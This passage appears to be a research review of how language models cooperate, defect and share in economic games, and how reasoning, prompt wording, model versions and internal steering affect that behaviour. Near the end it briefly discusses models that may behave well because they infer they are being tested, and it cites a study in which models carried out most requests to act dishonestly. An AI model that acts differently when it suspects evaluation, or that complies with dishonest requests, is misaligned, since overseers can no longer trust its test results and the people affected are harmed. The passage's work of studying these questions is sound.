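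An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations by switching reasoning on and off in one model while changing the goal, the story and the payoffs. The table gives the predicted effect of switching reasoning on. Unless stated otherwise, the player's goal is to earn points for itself.

| Version of the game | Reasoning makes the model selfish | Reasoning helps it pursue its goal | Reasoning leads to the textbook answer |
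|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-shot dilemma | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | Less cooperation |
| Same dilemma, with the goal of maximising the group's total | Less cooperation | More cooperation | Less cooperation |
| Same payoffs in an unfamiliar story | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | Little change |
| Familiar story, but cooperating now earns each player more | More cooperation | More cooperation | Less cooperation |

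Most studies use the ordinary dilemma, which can't distinguish between the explanations. If reasoning raised cooperation under the group goal, that would mean reasoning doesn't simply make the model selfish. If reasoning lowered cooperation in the last version, that would mean the model was answering a familiar question without checking the numbers. The model also needs to start from a moderate rate of cooperation. GPT-4o already cooperates 96 percent of the time, so its rate has almost no room to rise.

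## What the games reveal about a model's dispositions

When Li and Shirado gave GPT-4o a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 95 of 100 trials. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4o has a cooperative disposition. A disposition is a tendency to choose in a certain way that holds across wordings, games and stakes. If a model has one, a company can predict how an agent built on that model will treat its partners in situations nobody has tested. Getting from 95 cooperative moves to such a prediction takes four premises:

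- The model cooperated where cooperating could not pay.
- It understood that cooperating could not pay.
- It was not merely following an instruction, playing a human part or repeating a familiar answer.
- It behaves the same way in other settings.

Even if all four are true, they only support a prediction about behaviour. Whether the model cares about its partner is a further question.

### Whether cooperating could pay, and whether the model knew it

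The GPT-4o result already has a problem with the first of these, because the model was told that future interaction was uncertain. The threshold for δ with these payoffs is 0.5, so a self-interested player had a reason to cooperate if they thought another round was at least 50% likely and expected their partner to retaliate against defection.

An announced last round is a better test, because cooperating in it can't earn a later reward. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the leading Claude models still cooperated in about half of their games in round ten. Affonso concedes, though, that these models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices. The zero-risk games in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* also rule out later reward, but contributions in them helped nobody, so they are evidence that the models contribute by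 default and only weak evidence that they wish to help.

Asking a model whether it is cooperative is a weak test of whether it will cooperate. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) separates stated preferences, the principles a model gives in reply to general questions, from revealed preferences, the pattern in its choices in concrete cases. Economists drew this distinction for people, who tend to describe themselves in idealized or socially desirable ways. Abels and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models' stated or elicited preferences did not always predict what they did later.

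Models in the collective-risk game often answered factual questions correctly, such as which of two strategies earns more, and still didn't change their play. One explanation in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is that a question prompts the model to calculate, while a request to act triggers a default. If so, a model that answers correctly in a separate call may not have used that knowledge when it chose how to play.

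Changing the incentives is a more direct check. In that study, each model also played alongside scripted partners, for 1,000 games in total. The models made the best choices in 186 games, and in all of them the best choice was to pay an equal share. Someone who saw only those 186 games would think the models understood their incentives very well.

### Familiar answers

Goals and roles in a prompt can change a model's choices a great deal, so the best evidence of its dispositions comes from prompts that contain neither. Li and Shirado used such prompts, but the models may still have been repeating known results about the game from their training data.

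Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, built a set of tests for this. The study used twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and wrote each of five games in four versions:

- the standard game
- the same payoffs with a new cover story and new labels
- a new surface with different numbers
- payoffs under which the well-known result no longer pays.

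In the last version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the partner does. In the last version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing.

The ultimatum game most clearly distinguishes recalling how people play from calculating payoffs. People usually accept an offer of 37 out of 100, so a model that repeats what it has read about people should accept it too. A model that compares the payoffs should reject the offer, because rejecting it yields 40. Bin Tareaf presented responders with nine offers between 10 and 50 points, 20 times each, to find the offer at which each model began to accept.

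Only one model, the only one in the study trained in extended reasoning, put its threshold for accepting offers where the payoffs required. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. One acquired a threshold only when the payoffs changed, and then put it where people usually do. These results concern accepting offers rather than cooperating. But a model that accepts 37 when it could have 40 isn't choosing by the payoffs, and its moves in a familiar dilemma may not depend on them either. The success of a single reasoning model, which completed only part of the tests, is little evidence about reasoning models in general.

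Bin Tareaf also compared the models with people. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models started with contributions close to the human average, but none ended near the human level after ten rounds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no model cooperated within the human range. A model could match people in the first round by recalling a published average, but none matched the way people react to one another, which is harder.

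Presenting the same information differently had an effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. In one of them, swapping the order of the two moves lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Changing the content, such as by adding a selfish persona or moral labels for the moves, had an effect in 56 of 111 comparisons. So most models were usually unaffected by a new layout, but a researcher can't know in advance which model will be the exception.

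In one game in the same study, 24 copies of a model had to settle on a name from a list of ten, and at first they seemed to agree without any negotiation. Bin Tareaf then corrected for the shared order of the list by giving each copy the names in a different order. Agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. The shared order had helped the copies agree, and copies that cooperate with each other may likewise owe some of their success to a shared habit.

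### From defection to selfishness

Defection needs the same scrutiny before anyone calls a model selfish. In *CoopEval*, recent models nearly always defected in one-shot dilemmas, but the prompt had told them to maximise their own points. A selfish model would have defected there and cooperated in the repeated games, but so would a model that had no preference of its own and was only following the instruction, so the results can't be used to distinguish the two.

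DeepSeek-R1 is a better candidate for a selfish player, because it always defected in Li and Shirado's dilemmas without being given a goal. But it also gave to the other player in the dictator game and paid to punish third parties, which doesn't fit with selfishness. We can't infer a selfish disposition from its defection, because the behaviour doesn't carry over to these other games.

GPT-5 Nano is the strongest case of a model that seems disposed not to cooperate. It almost never cooperated across ten games, and its trust index was 0.03, the lowest of all 25 models. The index runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much a model sent in trust games. An instruction to maximise points is a less likely explanation for this behaviour, because Affonso's basic prompt contained only the rules, the history and a request for a move.

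This is a stable tendency to defect, but it is a poor way for a selfish player to earn points. In Affonso's standard dilemma, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. A selfish player who suspected that some partners reciprocate would at least have tried cooperating.

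GPT-5 Nano used the words "optimal" and "equilibrium" about three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6 in its written reasons. This is weak evidence that it treats each round as a textbook exercise. Its record is better described as defection by default than as selfishness.

### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso's study is the main source on how long models' dispositions last, if they exist, because it tested several generations of models on the same games. Each row of the table follows one line of models, and the experimental design stayed the same within each line. The figures are percentages of cooperative choices.

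| Line of models | Cooperation, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5, GPT-5 Mini 6.3 |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1, GPT-5 Nano 1.5 |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7, GPT-5.3 23.0, GPT-5.4 48.4 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3, Gemini 2.5 28.5, Gemini 3 56.8 |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2, Gemini 3.1 35.7 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0, Claude 4.6 70.9 |
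| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4, Claude 4.6 71.5 |

Affonso emphasises two opposite trends in cooperation, a fall at OpenAI from 50.3 to 1.5 percent and a rise at Google from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. Both trends hold for the companies' small models but not for their larger ones. Cooperation among OpenAI's larger models fell by more than half and then nearly recovered, and Google's newest Pro model cooperated much less than the one before it. Only Anthropic's larger models cooperated at a steady rate, and they span just two versions.

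Despite these exceptions, a company that replaces one version of a model with the next may find that the new one cooperates much more or less often. Affonso overstates the change in one example, where a company moves from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini and finds that its agent defects 33 times as often. According to the table, the defection rate rises from roughly 50 to 94 percent, which isn't quite double, and the newer model cooperates about one-eighth as often.

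Affonso also calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but the listed rates only partly support this. The developer accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in rates among the 25 models. However, the study has only seven developers, three of them with a single model each, and randomly shuffled developer names would still account for 25 percent on average. Rates for OpenAI's eight models alone range from 1.5 to 53.7 percent.

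Comparisons between small and large models have a further problem, because the two groups faced different opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, cooperated in 39.8 percent of its choices, about 30 points less than Opus 4.6. But its partners cooperated only half of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus. Haiku cooperated after 68.5 percent of cooperative moves and 5.1 percent of defections. With Opus's partners, those two rates would give

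0.724 × 0.685 + 0.276 × 0.051 ≈ 0.51

after the first round, instead of 0.37 with its own partners. The same calculation gives 0.68 for Opus. So the partners may explain a little under half of the gap, though this is only rough, because partners also react to how a model treats them.

Switching on extended reasoning changed cooperation only slightly, by half a point for Haiku 4.5 and two points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and Shirado found a much larger effect for most of their pairs, but a similar one for Claude.

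How much a game's wording affects cooperation depends on the model. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a rewording that left the rules unchanged cut Grok 4.20's average contribution from 35.1 to 20.6 units but hardly changed the other four models' contributions. Grok 4.20's higher contributions under the original wording are therefore weak evidence of a disposition to cooperate.

Affonso illustrates Opus 4.6's behavior with a reply in which the model keeps cooperating after a defection, but it rarely did this. Its record supports describing it as disposed to reciprocate.

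### From one game to another

A cooperative disposition should also appear in related games, and in Affonso's data it partly does. GPT-5 Nano was lowest on both cooperation and trust, and Anthropic's models had high averages on both. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception. It had a cooperation rate of 19.9 percent but a trust index of 0.59, not far below the study's highest, 0.66 for Opus 4.5. This is possibly because sending money in a trust game can be an investment, so a player may do it without wanting to cooperate.

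Models' demands in a bargaining game had little to do with how cooperative they were in other games. Each player demands a share, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Models asked for between 32 and 51 percent. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits, but the rules of the game may be a simpler explanation. A player who demands too much risks getting nothing, so both selfish and generous players have a reason to ask for about half, which leaves little room for their demands to differ.

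Affonso also looked for a few underlying dimensions that might summarise how the models behaved in all 38 games. The two strongest account for about 35 percent of the variation, so there is some common structure, but a single cooperativeness score could not predict most of a model's behaviour. Abels and colleagues similarly had mixed success predicting choices in social dilemmas from simpler tests.

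### Features inside one model

Researchers can also look for a disposition inside the model, as Zhang and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B and the dictator game. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that rewrites such a list as a mixture of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable idea.

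To find the features that matter for giving, Zhang and colleagues wrote two prompts that differed in one word, describing the dictator as "generous" in one and "selfish" in the other. They subtracted the model's internal numbers under one prompt from those under the other, and scored each feature by how closely it lined up with the difference. They repeated this with eight more pairs that changed the sum, the task or the adjectives. From roughly 8.5 million features, they selected those that scored highly and pointed the same way in all nine pairs, then kept the top 2,048.

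Next, they sorted these features by the other tasks that activated them. One group of 328 was more active on problems that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics. Another group of 327 was more active on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive.

To test whether the features affect giving, Zhang and colleagues left the word "generous" in the prompt but replaced the features' values with those recorded under "selfish". Changing the reasoning group lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, which is 38 percent of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Changing the quick-judgment group lowered it by 1.0 point, and changing a random set of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6.

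The researchers then used a neutral prompt and changed the model's internal numbers. Adding the generous-minus-selfish difference moved giving towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved giving towards zero. The same adjustment worked in games that the researchers had not used to find it. As first player in the trust game, the model invested 43.2 percent of its money with the generous adjustment, 2.8 percent with the selfish one and 16.4 percent with neither. Contributions to a public good moved in the same directions.

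This is the best evidence so far that a model's choices in different games share an internal cause, but "altruism" is a doubtful name for it. In the ultimatum game, the generous adjustment also raised the lowest offer the model would accept. Someone who insists on fair shares has a reason to become pickier, but an altruistic responder does not, since a rejection leaves the other player with nothing. Among the features the researchers could link to a strategy, about a third promoted fairness words such as "split" and "equal", and the rest promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal".

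The method finds features by contrasting two assigned characters, so the features may represent the role that the prompt assigns to the model. Adding them under a neutral prompt could then work much like adding the word "generous" to the prompt. The model already gives nearly half under the neutral prompt, and these experiments don't establish that the same features are responsible. A direct test would be to switch them off under the neutral prompt, without adding anything selfish. If the model still gave nearly half, something other than these features would explain its usual giving.

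Zhang and colleagues used three arithmetic puzzles to check that the adjustment doesn't just push numbers up or down, and the answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which may be why the model kept giving nearly the same answers. A stricter check would ask the model to divide 100 units between two accounts of its own, because no split is correct and nobody else benefits. The researchers also say that their features may capture only part of what produces the choices, and the results come from one small model.

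### Partners a model does not need

Most of the games so far give the players equal power. Reciprocity theory makes its starkest prediction when power is unequal. It predicts that a player who can take what it wants will stop cooperating, because it has nothing to fear from its partners. This is the new setting where people would most like a cooperative disposition to carry over.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. Four copies of a model share a pool of 120 dollars for up to twelve rounds. Each round, they take money out, and whatever is left doubles, up to a maximum of 120 dollars. If less than 12 dollars is left, the pool is gone for good. A player earns 1 point for every 3 dollars it takes, plus a quarter of whatever remains in the pool.

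In the basic game, all four players choose at the same time and can take up to 30 each. In the "boss" version, one player moves last, after seeing what the others took. In the "king" version, the last player can also take everything that is left.

A king depends on the pool, though not on the other players' goodwill. Suppose the other three take 15 each, which leaves 75. A king who takes it all earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes 15 earns 5 points for that and another 15 points from the 60 that remain, and the pool then refills to 120. Repeating this earns 20 points per round, or 240 over the whole game. A selfish king therefore does better by taking only 15 until the last round, when taking everything earns 25 points instead of 20.

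The table gives results for six of the eleven models, with five runs of each game. The payoffs are totals for all four players.

| Model | Payoff, equal players | One quarter of that | Payoff with a king | Runs with a king that lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,052 | 263 | 953 | 5 of 5 |
| o3 | 929 | 232 | 551 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 925 | 231 | 185 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 920 | 230 | 62 | 0 of 5 |
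| o4-mini | 611 | 153 | 54 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,032 | 258 | 42 | 0 of 5 |

For the last four models, the whole group with a king earned less than a single player did among equals. The king would therefore have been better off as an ordinary player among equals, even if it had received every point in its own group. The collapse was a breakdown of cooperation, as Borah says, but it also left the king much worse off, so these models also failed to look ahead.

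In the runs that lasted, GPT-4o and o3 as kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the final one. This resembles Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in round ten and is close to what a far-sighted selfish king would do, so their early restraint is weak evidence of concern for the others. GPT-4o became less reliable when the king could also misreport the size of the pool, and its groups then lasted in three of five runs.

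GPT-5's groups kept the pool alive in every run with equal players or a boss, but in none with a king. Both the boss and the king move last, so either the boss's 30-dollar limit or the word "king" explains the difference. Testing GPT-5 only among equals would have been a poor guide to its behaviour with unlimited power.

A model may also leave an advantage unused because it fails to recognize it, rather than out of restraint. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models negotiate a sale in which one side had either a good alternative and plenty of time or a poor alternative and a deadline. The models mostly ignored these conditions. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. One buyer, OpenAI's o4-mini, conceded most in a scenario where it held the advantage, apparently because it failed to recognize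 its own strength.

Power can also come from skill. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), stronger models took larger payoffs from weaker ones in a multi-turn ultimatum game. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a payoff of 83.35 as proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, though the rules gave it no advantage specific to that partner.

### Worthless points and other people's money

All of this evidence comes from games, and a model can't spend the points it wins, so giving them away is no sacrifice and keeping them isn't greed. One reply is that a disposition is only a tendency to choose, and some models do adjust their choices to the points at stake. But they do so most clearly when the prompt tells them to earn points. Experimenters can make the points matter by giving the model that goal, but then a model that keeps its points is following instructions.

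One possible solution is to make the points useful for something else. For example, an agent could need computing time to finish a job for its user and have a chance to take some from another agent, with no instruction about how to treat that agent. Holding back would then set back a goal the model already had.

When an agent hands over real money, the money usually belongs to its user. A person who gives half of their own 10 pounds to a stranger is generous, but an agent that gives away half of its user's 10 pounds may just be careless. The right choice depends on what the user wants and on what others may fairly expect.

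Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured the second of these. They asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate eleven ways of splitting 10 pounds in a dictator game. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half read that the person had left the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer in their group, so the ratings reflect what people believed others would approve of. Participants gave lower ratings when the model had made the split, although the most common response stayed the same. In a second experiment, people found it more acceptable to reject an offer from a machine than one from a person.

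So delegation doesn't seem to excuse a mean offer. An agent that splits its user's money equally may be following the norm that people would apply to the user. But Niszczota and Antoniou asked about social approval, and the owner of the money might disagree. To learn about the agent's own tendency, a researcher would have to state the user's wishes, vary them and see when the agent departs from them. It may rarely depart from them. Affonso cites a study by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which language models carried out 79 to 98 percent of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42 percent for people.

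### Recognised tests and past reward

A model that recognises a famous experiment may repeat the usual answer, but it may also behave well because it infers that it is being tested. Bin Tareaf's altered payoffs can catch a model that repeats what it has read, but not one that reads the new payoffs correctly and still chooses the move an evaluator would prefer. Bin Tareaf also asks each model, outside the game, to identify the experiment from its instructions, and includes a version whose prompt names the experiment.

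A result can still be valid when the model recognises the game. People who have taken an economics course recognise the prisoner's dilemma too, and they still have to decide what to do. But the model may behave differently when it doesn't recognise the situation as a game. Giving it a chance to cooperate or cheat during a long, ordinary task, with nothing to mark the choice as a game, would test this better than writing another cover story for the same four payoffs.

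The last difficulty is that training may already have rewarded the model for cooperating. Developers train their models partly on human judgments of which answers are better, and if the judges preferred generous answers, the training rewarded generosity. A model that cooperates in a one-shot game, where its partner can't repay it later, may therefore be doing what earned approval in training.

Biologists face a similar issue and distinguish what motivates an animal now from why that motive evolved. An animal may share food because of a feeling it has now, and it may have that feeling because sharing helped its ancestors. Affonso suggests a comparable distinction for language models. On this view, past reward explains where a tendency came from, and the tendency can still be real. People also learn to be fair from parents and neighbours they meet every day, and many then treat strangers fairly.

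Knowing where a model's habit came from helps predict its behavior. A habit that came from human approval should be strongest in situations like the ones people judged, such as a direct question about how to share ten dollars. It may be much weaker in a long exchange between two agents that no person will read. A developer can also change such a habit, deliberately or not, when it next trains a model, which would be consistent with the large differences between versions.

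It is still unclear how much of the cooperation comes from this training. Affonso suggests that the Claude models' high cooperation rates reflect constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, but adds that observational data can't identify the cause. A developer could find out by running the same games on one model before and after that stage of its training.
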